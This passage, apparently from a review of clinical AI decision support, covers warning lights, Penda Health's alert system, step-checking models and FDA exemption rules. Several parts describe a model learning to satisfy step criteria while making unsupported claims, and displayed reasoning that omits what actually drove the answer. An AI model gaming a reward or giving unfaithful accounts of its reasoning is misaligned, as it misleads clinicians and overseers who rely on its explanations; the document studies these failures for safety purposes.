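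One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, beside each recommendation, a numerical rating with a traffic light. To set the light, three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averaged their ratings. The trial's registration, as listed by ClinicalTrials.Veeva, specifies red for an average below ChatGPT's accuracy on the tests, green for 100%, and orange for anything in between.

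Suppose ChatGPT's accuracy on the tests is 90% and two of the models are 95% confident in a recommendation. The light turns red only if the third model is less than 80% confident. A single model can therefore trigger a warning, but only if its confidence is well below that of the other two.

Doctors who saw the warnings scored 7.6 points higher (1.4 to 13.9), a good result for something that takes seconds to read. The accuracy figure probably contributed little, since it would have greatly overstated the accuracy of these recommendations, half of which were wrong. The number beside the light may not have helped much either, because probabilities did not make the students in Khanna and colleagues' study more cautious when an explanation came with them. But the doctors saw all these cues together, so we can't tell from the trial which of them worked.

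The score also covers all six cases, so it could hide a decline on those where the AI's recommendation was sound. If the whole gain came from the three flawed recommendations, it would be about 15 points on those cases. But a gain of 20 points on the flawed recommendations and a loss of 5 on the sound ones, because doctors rejected good advice, would give nearly the same average. The difference would matter a great deal in practice, where the AI is wrong much less often. If the AI were wrong 10% of the time, the warnings would raise the average score by 1.5 points in the first scenario and lower it by 2.5 in the second.

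The models that supply the warning may also make the same error as the adviser. GPT-5.1 was both the adviser and one of the three raters. This probably did little harm in the trial, because the researchers had inserted the errors and GPT-5.1 might well have given a different answer. In ordinary use it would be rating its own mistakes. Models from different companies can also make the same mistake when something in the patient's record misleads them. If a triage note says "probably reflux", all three may follow it, just as a bare assertion misled every model that Linzmayer and Elhadad tested. The light could then be orange or even green for a patient with a heart attack.

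### Asking doctors to judge the AI for themselves

A simpler measure is to make doctors stop and consider whether the AI is right. Everett and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) in which such "cognitive forcing" reduced overreliance on AI. In medicine, Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024) had less success with a very light version, described in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*.

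Researchers gave 20 doctors at a Japanese university hospital 20 patient histories, each with an AI's list of ten possible diagnoses. The doctors had three minutes per patient to name up to three diagnoses. Half of them also had to say whether the AI's list included the correct diagnosis, which it did for half the patients. The researchers hoped this question would make the doctors' trust match the AI's actual accuracy.

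The doctors who answered whether the correct diagnosis was on the list diagnosed 41.5% of patients correctly, compared with 46% for the others. With ten doctors in each group, the true effect could be anything from a gain of about 4 percentage points to a loss of about 13. Those who answered the question said the correct diagnosis was on the list 87% of the time when it was there and 64% of the time when it was missing.

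The question made doctors pause and think but gave them no new information. A doctor who can't diagnose the patient usually can't tell whether the list contains the right diagnosis. Sakamoto and colleagues found that doctors diagnosed the patient correctly 54.5% of the time when they had judged the list correctly and 20.8% of the time when they had not. The researchers treat judging the list correctly as something that helps doctors diagnose correctly, but the effect probably runs mostly the other way, since a doctor who knows the diagnosis can look for it on the list.

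The question may even have raised doctors' trust in the AI. At the end of the study, the doctors who had answered it estimated the AI's accuracy at 72.5% on average, compared with 45% among the other doctors. The AI's true accuracy for these patients was 50%. The study was so small that the difference between the groups could be due to chance. Longer or more demanding reflection might work better, particularly if doctors have to return to the patient's record for evidence.

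### Links, counterarguments and fewer explanations

Links to sources do offer new information, if the doctor opens them. A link to the diagnostic criteria for bipolar disorder would expose an invented criterion, but not a misread haemoglobin or a diagnosis the AI had copied from the triage note. The doctors in Qazi and colleagues' earlier trial could consult ordinary reference sources, yet flawed recommendations still lowered their scores. Links might have helped them by making it faster to look things up, but a doctor first has to suspect that something needs checking.

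An explanation that includes evidence against its own diagnosis could raise that suspicion. For the man with chest pain, it would have to mention his age and the missing troponin test. The comparison table used by Everett and colleagues comes close to this format because it listed evidence against each diagnosis. But both groups had access to the table, so the trial can't show how much that evidence contributed. GPT-4 also failed to produce the table in 10% of the cases where doctors answered first, although its prompt required one.

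The wider evidence on how to present reasons is mixed. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, of which 53 dealt with explanations or displays of uncertainty. In 38 of these 53, features such as heat maps, similar cases or confidence scores made the AI easier to interpret and improved diagnosis. But 22 reported that some formats took more mental effort or made people rely on the AI too much. Some studies are in both groups, so a format can help and harm in the same experiment.

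Showing fewer explanations would save clinicians reading time and give them fewer chances to be persuaded. Khanna and colleagues' simulations gave little support for using the AI's confidence or the reader's skill to choose which explanations to show. Another approach is to show explanations only when the AI disagrees with the clinician. Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, has tried a similar approach with real patients.

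### Alerts that appear only when a plan looks wrong

Penda's software, AI Consult, runs in the background while a clinician writes up a visit. Most of its users are clinical officers, who treat patients without a doctor after three years of training and a supervised year of practice. When the clinician finishes a field such as the diagnosis or the prescription, GPT-4o reviews the record and returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick. Yellow appears as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before going on, but they can still keep their plan.

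WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a case in which Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, saw a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose and thought he had a cold. A yellow alert flagged his raised heart rate and recommended that she check his heart. Through the stethoscope she heard a whoosh, and a specialist later confirmed a congenital heart defect. The alert suggested a check that Njeri could make herself, so she did not have to decide whether an argument was convincing.

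The timing of the alerts was hard to get right. Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to reverse. Penda also chose GPT-4o over slower reasoning models because late alerts are of little use. Early versions produced too many red alerts about gaps in the patient's history, so Penda accepted a more lenient standard.

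Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied nearly 40,000 visits to 106 clinicians. Penda had randomly assigned about half of the clinicians to use the software. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis. Physicians who did not know which clinicians had the software reviewed a random sample of the records. Diagnostic errors were 16% less common with the software (roughly 29% of visits, compared with 35% without it), and treatment errors were 13% less common (roughly 49%, compared with 57%).

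These error rates are high partly because the standard was demanding and partly because judgments about errors are uncertain. Two physicians reviewing the same visit agreed only modestly better than chance on whether it contained an error. This uncertainty affects both groups of clinicians, so it doesn't explain the difference between them.

The alerts did little until Penda's managers pressed clinicians to act on them. At the start, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, about the same share as among clinicians who never saw the alerts. Treatment errors in the first month were only 4% lower with the software, a difference that could be due to chance. Managers then coached clinicians individually and showed them how they compared with their colleagues, and the share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%. Clinicians also began to avoid mistakes before the software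 flagged them. The share of visits in which the first check of any part of the record came back red fell from 45% to 35%.

A green tick could still cause false reassurance. Penda added it because clinicians were waiting to see whether an alert would appear, but Njeri describes some of the feedback as "you're on the right track". The table shows how often the reviewing physicians found an error for each colour of the final check.

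| Final colour | Diagnostic error | Treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% |
| Green | 21% | 34% |

Errors were about twice as common after red as after green, so the colours clearly carry information. But a clinician who took green to mean "correct" would be wrong about one diagnosis in five and one treatment in three, at least by the reviewers' standard. A tick is less persuasive than six paragraphs of reasons, but it gives the clinician no reasoning to check.

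Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) later tested whether AI Consult affects patients' health. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, they randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it and followed 9,691 of their patients for two weeks. Treatment failed, for example because symptoms did not resolve, in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

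WEMU reports this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, but the decrease appears only after the adjustment. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told WEMU that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference, because treatment rarely fails in primary care. The trial therefore rules out a large benefit but not a small one.

A panel of Kenyan family physicians rated the records more highly when clinicians had the software. The odds that the recorded diagnosis was appropriate were 1.74 times as high, and the odds for the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. Some of this improvement may reflect better notes rather than better care, because the software prompts clinicians to fill gaps in the record. The researchers found no clear difference in the correct use of antibiotics or in the diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure.

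The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It judged 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases and partly in 57%, and the panel considered their response unjustified in 72%. So the main problem in this trial was that clinicians rejected good advice. The trial did not use the incentives that had helped before. In *Kenya Study Shows AI Cut Medical Errors but Exposes Deeper Implementation Challenges*, Sofi describes two deaths during the earlier study that might have been prevented if clinicians had followed the alerts. In one, the clinician had ignored several red alerts.

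Some of the advice was harmful. Penda audited 100 responses from an earlier version, which clinicians had to call up themselves, and found none unsafe. A larger review from 2026, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, covered 1,469 records from July to September 2024, and its panel of physicians found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of them. At that rate, a sample of 100 would almost always include some harmful advice, so the two groups of reviewers must have applied different standards or seen different kinds of case. Pressing clinicians to resolve every red alert would also make them follow bad alerts more often.

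AI Consult cost about four US cents per patient to run, but its effect on the length of visits is less clear. In the trial by Agweyu and colleagues, the median consultation took 11 minutes with or without it. In the earlier study, according to Sofi, the median visit took 16.4 minutes with the software and 13.0 without. Managers in that study were urging clinicians to act on the alerts, and checking a patient again takes time.

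### Relying on patients' outcomes

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians correct their trust in an AI after seeing what happens to their patients. They ran two online experiments with 223 physicians, each of whom treated 60 fictitious patients who had an invented disease. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

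The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, 70% recovered with or without it. Afterwards the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. Vinas and colleagues took the correct rating to be the difference between the two recovery rates.

| | Effective drug | Useless drug |
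|---|---|---|
| Gave the drug to "highly sensitive" patients | 89% | 78% |
| Gave the drug to "less sensitive" patients | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 70 | 68 |
| Rated effectiveness, "less sensitive" | 51 | 47 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

Physicians believed the labels in both experiments, and in the second they also believed that an ineffective drug worked. Their general attitudes to AI made no detectable difference in the first experiment, the only one that measured them.

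Physicians who followed the labels missed much of the evidence against the labels. In the first experiment, the average physician left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, far too few to show how such patients fare without the drug. The ratings for this group were close to 70 in both experiments, which matches the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Many physicians may therefore have judged the drug by its apparent successes without comparing them with recoveries among untreated patients. That comparison was possible in the second experiment, where the average physician left about 19 "less sensitive" patients untreated and would have seen about 13 of them recover.

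The experiments may exaggerate how poorly doctors learn from outcomes. The physicians knew nothing about the disease or the drug, so they had no medical reason to doubt the labels, and many probably assumed that someone had already tested the AI. Vinas and colleagues accept that some of this deference may have been sensible. Every patient had a label, so the experiments can't show whether physicians would have trusted an AI's label more than a colleague's. The team had earlier seen the same pattern in members of the public.

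In other ways the task was easier than practice. The physicians saw 60 results in a row, each within moments of the decision, whereas a doctor who sends a patient home with reflux may never learn that the patient had a heart attack. A hospital can learn more from outcomes than any one doctor, because it can pool and compare them across many patients, including those whose doctors rejected the AI's advice. Penda could make this kind of comparison because AI Consult also ran silently for clinicians without access to it and recorded the alerts they would have seen.

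## Software that checks each reasoning step

A step checker, usually an LLM itself, examines a medical AI's reasoning before the clinician relies on it. Hospitals can also find the AI's mistakes by tracking patients' outcomes, but only after the mistakes have affected someone.

The software first divides the reasoning into steps. The checker then reads the patient's case and the steps, and estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that each step is correct. For the tired patient whose haemoglobin of 13.8 the model misread as 8.3, a good checker might score the four steps 0.10, 0.95, 0.94 and 0.96, because the last three would be reasonable if the first were true.

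The software must then turn these scores into one decision. Their average is 0.74, which looks acceptable even though the argument ends in a needless endoscopy. Many systems therefore use the lowest score, here 0.10. *MAPLE* (Fan, Pu and colleagues, 2026) justifies this rule by arguing that a single wrong step can invalidate a medical conclusion. *EviGen* (Li, Burre and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the scores instead, which would give 0.08 or 0.09 here. If the result is too low, the software can flag the suspect step for the clinician, or discard the reasoning and have the model try again.

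A checker that judges a chain of reasoning by its worst step rejects chains with a harmless slip, and it is more likely to reject long chains. If it wrongly rejected 1% of sound steps and its mistakes were independent, it would reject about 10% of sound ten-step chains.

The main alternative to checking each step is to score only the final answer. This is easier, because developers can train the scorer on any question with a known answer. But it can't show where the reasoning went wrong, and it gives full marks to reasoning that reaches the right diagnosis through an invented test result.

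### How a checker learns what a wrong step looks like

A step checker needs labeled examples of reasoning steps. Experts can label them, but their time is expensive. A common shortcut is to have a model finish the reasoning many times from a given step and count how often it reaches the correct answer. On hard questions this mislabels good steps, because the model may continue from a good step and still fail every time.

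In *Med-PRM*, Yun, Sohn and colleagues (2025) gave a large LLM the question, the correct answer and relevant medical documents, and had it label each reasoning step. They then trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on those labels. They put the cost of the dataset at under $20.

In one example, a patient has suspected Graves' disease, a thyroid disorder that can affect the eyes. Steps 1 and 2 correctly connect the symptoms to the thyroid. Step 5 wrongly attributes double vision and eye pain to overactive nerves, when they come from an immune attack on the tissue around the eye, and the final answer is wrong. A label based on the final answer would mark every step wrong, and the shortcut gave steps 1 and 2 low scores. The LLM with the documents marked those two steps correct and steps 5 and 6 incorrect, as medical experts did.

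Across 180 steps, the LLM's labels correlated with the experts' at 0.74 on easy questions and 0.71 on hard ones. Labels from the shortcut correlated nearly as well on easy questions, but only at 0.31 to 0.34 on hard ones. This supports the method, although the steps came from only six questions. The LLM was also given the correct answer when it labelled the steps, which the finished checker won't have with a real patient.

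The finished checker receives documents that the software finds by searching medical sources, using the question and one of the model's attempts to answer it. In a case of excess amniotic fluid, the model's fifth step listed posterior urethral valves, a blockage that stops a fetus passing urine, as a possible cause. According to a retrieved document, the blockage reduces the fluid. The checker's scores were high up to step 4 and dropped sharply at step 5, while a conventional checker without the document still rated that step fairly high.

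*Med-PRM* retrieves its documents once. In *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a checker called Med-TIV that can search repeatedly. It reads the reasoning, looks up a doubtful claim in medical abstracts and textbooks, reads the results, and may search again before it gives a verdict. In training, it earned a reward when its verdict matched the label and its output followed the required format. It needs no step labels. It judges the chain as a whole instead of scoring each step, and writes a critique to justify the verdict.

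### What checkers add to the accuracy of answers

Researchers usually test a checker by having a model answer the same question many times and using the checker to choose among the answers. Taking the most common answer already improves accuracy, so the checker's contribution is any improvement beyond that. The table shows results on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam.

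| Checker | Model answering | One attempt | Vote alone | Vote with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Med-PRM* | Llama-3.1-8B | 68.8% | 74.9% | 78.2% |
| Med-TIV | Qwen2.5-7B | 61.0% | 66.4% | 75.3% |
| Med-TIV | Qwen2.5-32B | 73.2% | 75.3% | 76.0% |

*Med-PRM* raised accuracy by 9.4 points, but voting alone accounts for 6.1 of them. Med-TIV raised the smaller Qwen model's voting accuracy by almost 9 points and the larger one's by less than 1 point. A likely reason is that Med-TIV was built on Llama-3.1-8B, which scores about 71% on these questions without help. When it checks a model that scores 61%, some of the gain comes from using a stronger model. Current models answer such questions far better than any of these, so the gains may not carry over to them.

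Searching added little to the checker's benefit. In a separate comparison, Zhang and colleagues found that training the checker without search raised the smaller Qwen model's score from 61.0% to 69.6%, and adding search raised it to 70.5%. Exam questions mostly test established knowledge, so searching might matter more for rare diseases or new drugs.

Developers can also use step scores to train the model that writes the reasoning. In *FaithMed*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) worked with clinicians on a list of yes-or-no criteria, such as whether a step looks for relevant evidence and applies it to the patient. An LLM judged each step against the criteria that applied to it. A small model trained with these scores averaged 61.2% across seven medical tests, compared with 56.5% for one rewarded only for correct answers.

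"Faithful" in that paper's title means that the steps are supported by evidence, not that they reflect what determined the answer. The researchers also concede that a model may learn to satisfy the criteria while still making unsupported claims, which could make false reassurance worse because the model would look careful. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this problem as a general weakness of rewarding steps, since a badly specified reward is easy to exploit.

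### How many wrong steps checkers find

MedPRMBench, the collection of sound and deliberately flawed medical reasoning described earlier, directly tests whether software can tell a clinician which step is wrong. This is a different task from choosing the best of 64 attempts.

Its main score is built from a measure called F1. For wrong steps, F1 combines precision (the share of flagged steps that are really wrong) with recall (the share of wrong steps that the checker flags):

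F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. The benchmark averages the F1 for wrong steps and the F1 for correct steps, so a checker can't score well by flagging every step or none.

Zheng and colleagues tested 20 general and medical LLMs by prompting them to judge each step. They also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, as a checker on 6,870 similar questions. The table shows how four of the checkers did on the flawed chains.

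| Checker | Wrong steps caught | Correct steps accepted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 79.0% | 74.3% | 75.4% |
| QwQ-32B, prompted | 85.7% | 15.9% | 39.0% |
| *Med-PRM* | 83.8% | 39.9% | 56.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained for the task | 75.7% | 95.2% | 86.6% |

The trained checker caught slightly fewer wrong steps than GPT-5.4, the best-scoring prompted model, but scored 11 points higher because it raised far fewer false alarms. GPT-5.4 rejected about a quarter of the correct steps, and a doctor who saw that many mistaken flags would soon stop reading them.

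*Med-PRM* did worse still, rejecting 60% of correct steps, though a different cut-off for its scores might have given a better balance. Yet it seems to be the more useful of the two trained checkers for choosing answers. It raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B's vote on MedQA by 3.4 points, while the checker trained by Zheng and colleagues added 1.0 point in a similar test. A vendor's claim that a checker improves accuracy is therefore weak evidence that its flags are worth showing to anyone.

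The trained checker flagged the first wrong step in 92.3% of flawed chains. In 89.0%, it did so without wrongly flagging an earlier step. This is a strong result for a small model, but its success varied greatly with the kind of error:

| Error | Share of wrong steps caught |
|---|---|
| Altered number | 97.5% |
| Dismissal of other valid solutions | 96.8% |
| Invented finding or result | 86.4% |
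| Missing safety check | 68.8% |
| Wrong medical fact | 67.2% |
| Missing prerequisite | 53.4% |

The software failed to flag nearly half of the missing prerequisites and almost a third of the missing safety checks. For example, a prerequisite is missing when a recommendation for a CT scan with contrast dye doesn't include checking the patient's kidneys. The software is weakest at catching these omissions, which a clinician without task expertise is also likely to miss.

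More training examples can narrow the gap. Adding examples with missing safety checks raised the detection rate for those errors by 20 percentage points, but it also raised the false alarm rate on sound reasoning chains by 1.6 points.

### How many alerts would be real

Even a low false-alarm rate can produce many false alerts if most of the reasoning is sound. Zheng and colleagues' checker raised a false alarm on 2.1% of sound reasoning chains when trained on labels that physicians had reviewed, and on 5.6% when trained on unreviewed labels.

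Suppose a hospital runs the checker on 10,000 AI answers. The calculation rests on these assumptions:

- The reasoning contains at least one wrong step in 5% of answers. This figure is only illustrative.
- Each answer produces at most one alert, however many steps the checker flags.
- Both versions catch 92.3% of flawed answers, the rate at which the checker flagged the first error in the test. The unreviewed version actually caught fewer wrong steps, so this flatters it.
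- Errors in the hospital are as easy to detect as those in the test, and sound reasoning sets off as many false alarms.

The checker would flag 462 of the 500 flawed answers. The reviewed version would also flag about 200 of the 9,500 sound answers (2.1%), so 70% of its 662 alerts would be correct. The unreviewed version would flag 532 sound answers, and only 46% of its alerts would be correct.

| Answers with a wrong step | Share of alerts that are real, reviewed labels | Share of alerts that are real, unreviewed labels |
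|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31% | 14% |
| 5% | 70% | 46% |
| 20% | 92% | 80% |

As the AI improves, a larger share of the same checker's alerts will therefore be false. If only 1% of answers were flawed, more than two-thirds of the alerts would be false even with the reviewed labels. A correct alert also means only that some step is wrong, and the diagnosis may still be right, as it was for the patient with the invented tumour-marker result.

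### Errors made on purpose and errors made by accident

The assumption most likely to fail is that real errors are as easy to detect as those in the test. Errors inserted on purpose can leave traces in the wording. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple word-based classifier on single steps, without the question or the rest of the chain. Given one wrong and one correct step, it would identify the wrong one about 75% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Some of this performance is legitimate, since a false statement can be recognisable without context, but the classifier may also have learned the style of the inserted errors.

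They also paired each chain of reasoning with an unrelated question. Most steps should then have stopped making sense, but the trained checker gave the same verdict on about 97% of them. It seems to judge mainly whether a step sounds right in general or fits the surrounding steps, and much less whether it fits the patient. That may be enough to catch an altered number that clashes with the rest of the chain, but it is poor protection against the misread haemoglobin.

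Li and colleagues compared inserted and natural errors more directly. Their system reads years of a patient's records, predicts a risk such as ADHD or death within a year, and writes an explanation. Its checker ranked an original explanation above a deliberately damaged version 98.8% of the time. The researchers then had a model write ten explanations for each of 300 patients, without inserting any errors, and the checker ranked them. Another LLM judged whether the reasoning in each explanation was coherent. Among the explanations the checker ranked first, 57% passed, compared with 42% of those it ranked last. The pass rate showed no steady trend across the ranks in between. The checker could identify some of the worst explanations, but its rankings were otherwise a poor indicator of coherent reasoning.

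*Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation* (2025) reports a similar contrast for AI-written medical notes. Its checker distinguished good notes from ones with errors 98.8% of the time, but picked the note physicians preferred only 56.2% of the time. Preference is partly a matter of taste, so natural errors alone don't explain the lower second score.

Simpler software can catch some errors more reliably. The system built by Li and colleagues must quote the patient's record for every factor it cites, and a text search confirms that the quotation is there. This would expose a misquoted haemoglobin value without any medical judgment. When GPT-4o-mini explained ADHD risk from patients' full records, only 9% of its explanations had all five quotations and citations correct. That rose to 73% when software picked out the relevant passages first. *Beyond Outcome Verification*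 uses fixed rules to check the steps in judging medical studies' risk of bias, where guidelines set out the criteria, but few diagnoses follow such definite rules.

### Reasoning that passes every check

Like the models behind the traffic-light warnings, a checker can share the mistakes of the model it checks. Fan and colleagues note that voting among a model's attempts has this problem, because the attempts share blind spots and can agree on the same coherent but wrong explanation. Retrieved documents help only if they address the mistake. Zhang and colleagues note that their document collection may lack recent findings, rare diseases and regional guidelines.

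A search based on the model's reasoning can repeat the model's mistake. If the model attributes the man's chest pain to reflux, the search may return accurate documents confirming that large meals bring on reflux and antacids relieve it. Each displayed step would pass the check, even though the man could be having a heart attack.

Those steps would also pass if the model had really copied its diagnosis from the triage note, because a step checker tests only whether steps are correct. Monitoring the reasoning trace for misleading influences addresses the separate problem of whether the steps are faithful to how the model reached its diagnosis.

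A product might label reasoning that passes the check "verified". In the example with 5% flawed answers, only about 0.4% of the unflagged answers would contain a wrong step, so the label would be informative. But if the only error in each flawed answer were a missing prerequisite, which the checker catches 53.4% of the time, it would miss 233 of the 500, and about 2.4% of the "verified" answers would be flawed. The risk would fall by only about half, while the label might lead a doctor to stop checking. *Rethinking LLM Verification* (2026) also warns that clinicians may rely too much on a model's refusal to answer as a safety signal. If a model sometimes declines, a reader may assume that it is right whenever it does answer.

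None of these studies tested whether a checker's flags help clinicians reject wrong advice. The 86 physicians who worked on MedPRMBench reviewed its test material and did not use the checker on patients. The closest evidence is Qazi and colleagues' trial of traffic-light warnings, but those lights rated whole recommendations. A flag on one step could work better by showing clinicians where to look. It could also mislead them, because the step that looks wrong may not be the one that caused the error.

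Li and colleagues showed their system's explanations to seven medical students. Six preferred these explanations to both a standard LLM explanation and the raw evidence. But the students found the standard explanation easier to use, perhaps because it had no scores or flags to interpret. They had no access to the patients' records, so they had to assume the predictions were right and the quotations genuine. The researchers say they have not tested whether showing the flags improves review, and they call the checker a preliminary screening tool.

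## What the law requires a decision-support tool to show

Hospitals can decide whether to add warnings or step checkers, but the law influences what makers display. In the United States, a tool is exempt from medical device regulation if clinicians can review the basis for its advice and it meets certain other conditions. The European Union has no such exemption. Its AI Act requires makers to inform users and allow for human oversight, but these rules will not apply to medical devices until August 2028.

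### The US exemption for advice a clinician can review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much of the software that helps to diagnose or treat disease as a medical device. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some clinical decision support. The exemption is section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, and govinfo, the government's library of official texts, publishes the wording. A software function must meet four conditions:

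- It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or clinical guidelines.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- Its maker intends it to let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, and not to have the professional rely primarily on them.

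The exemption excludes software that analyses images, which rules out many tools however well they explain their output. An AI that reads chest X-rays or photographs of moles is therefore a device, but software that works from a radiologist's written report can still qualify for the exemption.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the statute's conditions. The current version, dated January 29, 2026, makes a minor correction to the January 6 version, which replaced guidance from 2022. The law firm Cooley calls the January 6 changes incremental in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). The guidance is not binding, and makers may comply with the statute in other ways.

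Step-by-step text often argues for a single diagnosis. The FDA holds that exempt software should offer options and not direct the clinician, so a tool that gives one specific answer falls outside the exemption. But the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against such a tool if only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other conditions. Its examples include software that names a single diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable. The weakness of this policy is that the software itself may have to assess whether the alternatives are improbable, and a model that assigns high confidence to a wrong diagnosis will also underestimate the alternatives.

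A tool that misses a condition is a device, and the FDA can require its maker to submit it for review before sale. The health secretary can also bring an exempt function back under device rules after finding that its use would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The secretary must first publish the evidence and allow at least 30 days for comment, and must consider whether professionals have a reasonable opportunity to review the basis for the advice.

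### What the FDA asks makers to disclose

The FDA's recommendations cover much more than the reasons for a single answer. In the Wuhan experiment, GPT-4o recommended atorvastatin for a man with high triglycerides and explained why. Its explanation is a realistic example to compare with the recommendations, because the FDA says that a tool that lists cholesterol-lowering drugs for a doctor to consider can qualify for the exemption.

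| What the FDA recommends disclosing | What the explanation for atorvastatin provides |
|---|---|
| The tool's purpose, intended users and intended patients | Nothing |
| The medical information the tool requires, and how to obtain it | The blood results it cites, but no list of required information |
| How the maker developed and tested the tool, including the data and the results of clinical studies | Nothing |
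| Relevant facts about the patient, including missing or unexpected data | His blood results and heart attack, but no mention of anything missing |

Makers can put most of this in the product's labelling, so a tool with no chain of thought could supply most of what the FDA wants. A chain of thought alone would leave out much of it. The FDA also considers it helpful to show clinicians how the software applied its logic to the patient, for example by matching the patient's data to a guideline's criteria. It wants the most important information first, to avoid overloading the reader, and it expects an adequate explanation even for complex or proprietary software.

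Two of the FDA's examples show how a tool can fail to explain the basis for its advice. One suggests follow-up after a mammogram, using the written report and the patient's record. The maker describes the tool's purpose, users and training data in general terms, but doesn't adequately disclose which information the tool considers or which variables most influenced its recommendations. The other ranks treatments for depression using a database of clinical studies. It identifies the patient information it uses but doesn't provide the full studies or show which ones best match the patient. Both tools are devices, even though the decisions aren't urgent and users have time to review the advice.

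### Urgent decisions and automation bias

The FDA does not accept that a clinician can review the basis for advice on a critical, time-sensitive decision, because the clinician is unlikely to have enough time. Software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease may fall outside device rules, but software that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours will not. Another of the FDA's examples of a device is software that combines findings from written heart-tracing reports with blood tests to identify patients who may be having a heart attack. A tool that advised on the man with chest pain in the emergency department would probably be a device for the same reason, even if its displayed reasoning were perfectly faithful.

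*Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a set of slides for an FDA webinar, explains that the agency no longer reads a time limit into the condition about recommendations. It still considers urgency when it assesses whether a clinician can review the basis for the advice.

The FDA's reasoning is based partly on automation bias. The agency distinguishes errors of commission, such as following incorrect advice, from errors of omission, such as failing to act because no alert appeared. It argues that the bias increases when people must act urgently, and it considers how automated the software is.

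Time pressure is a sensible criterion, but extra time does not guarantee a good review. The AI-trained doctors in Qazi and colleagues' first trial had an average of about 12 minutes per case, and planted errors still lowered their scores. The guidance also assumes that the intended professional has enough training to understand the basis for the advice. A family doctor may have enough time to read an explanation of a rare skin disease but lack the expertise to judge it.

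### Whether an unfaithful chain makes the basis reviewable

Suppose the record of the man with high triglycerides also contains an old note from another doctor recommending atorvastatin, and the model copies that recommendation. Its displayed steps cite only the cholesterol results and the earlier heart attack. The doctor can confirm every statement in those steps, but they are unfaithful because they omit the note that determined the answer.

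The maker could argue that the tool still meets the review condition. The statute refers to the basis for the recommendation, which could mean the medical evidence that supports it rather than the computation that produced it. A doctor who checks the blood results against a current guideline can decide whether atorvastatin is appropriate without knowing about the note. Doctors judge colleagues' advice in much the same way, since the reasons a colleague gives may not be the ones that first suggested the answer.

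The maker could also point to the word "intended" in the statute. The exemption depends on what the maker intends the software to do, so an occasional unfaithful explanation would not necessarily end it. This argument would be harder to make if the maker's own tests had shown that the displayed steps often omit what determined the answer.

Critics have a good reply based on the FDA's wording. The agency faults the mammogram tool for not showing the key variables that "influenced the recommendations", which refers to causes. By that standard, the atorvastatin steps are misleading as well as incomplete, because they direct the doctor to the blood results when the note was the main influence. In its guidance, the FDA also asks makers to identify the inputs used to generate a recommendation, and the displayed steps leave out the decisive one. Critics could add that a doctor's review is hardly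 independent if the doctor sees only the evidence the model selected.

The critics' reading of the law is better when a maker presents the steps as the software's actual reasoning. A maker has a stronger case if it presents the steps as supporting evidence, lists everything the model read and publishes good validation results. The doctor would then see that the model had read the old note, but not how much the note affected the output.

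The guidance does not settle the dispute. None of its examples involves an LLM that writes its own reasons, and it does not call for makers to test faithfulness. According to the guidance, some makers may need to do usability testing, but doctors in such a test could understand the displayed steps perfectly even if the steps were unfaithful. A hint test would check faithfulness more directly.

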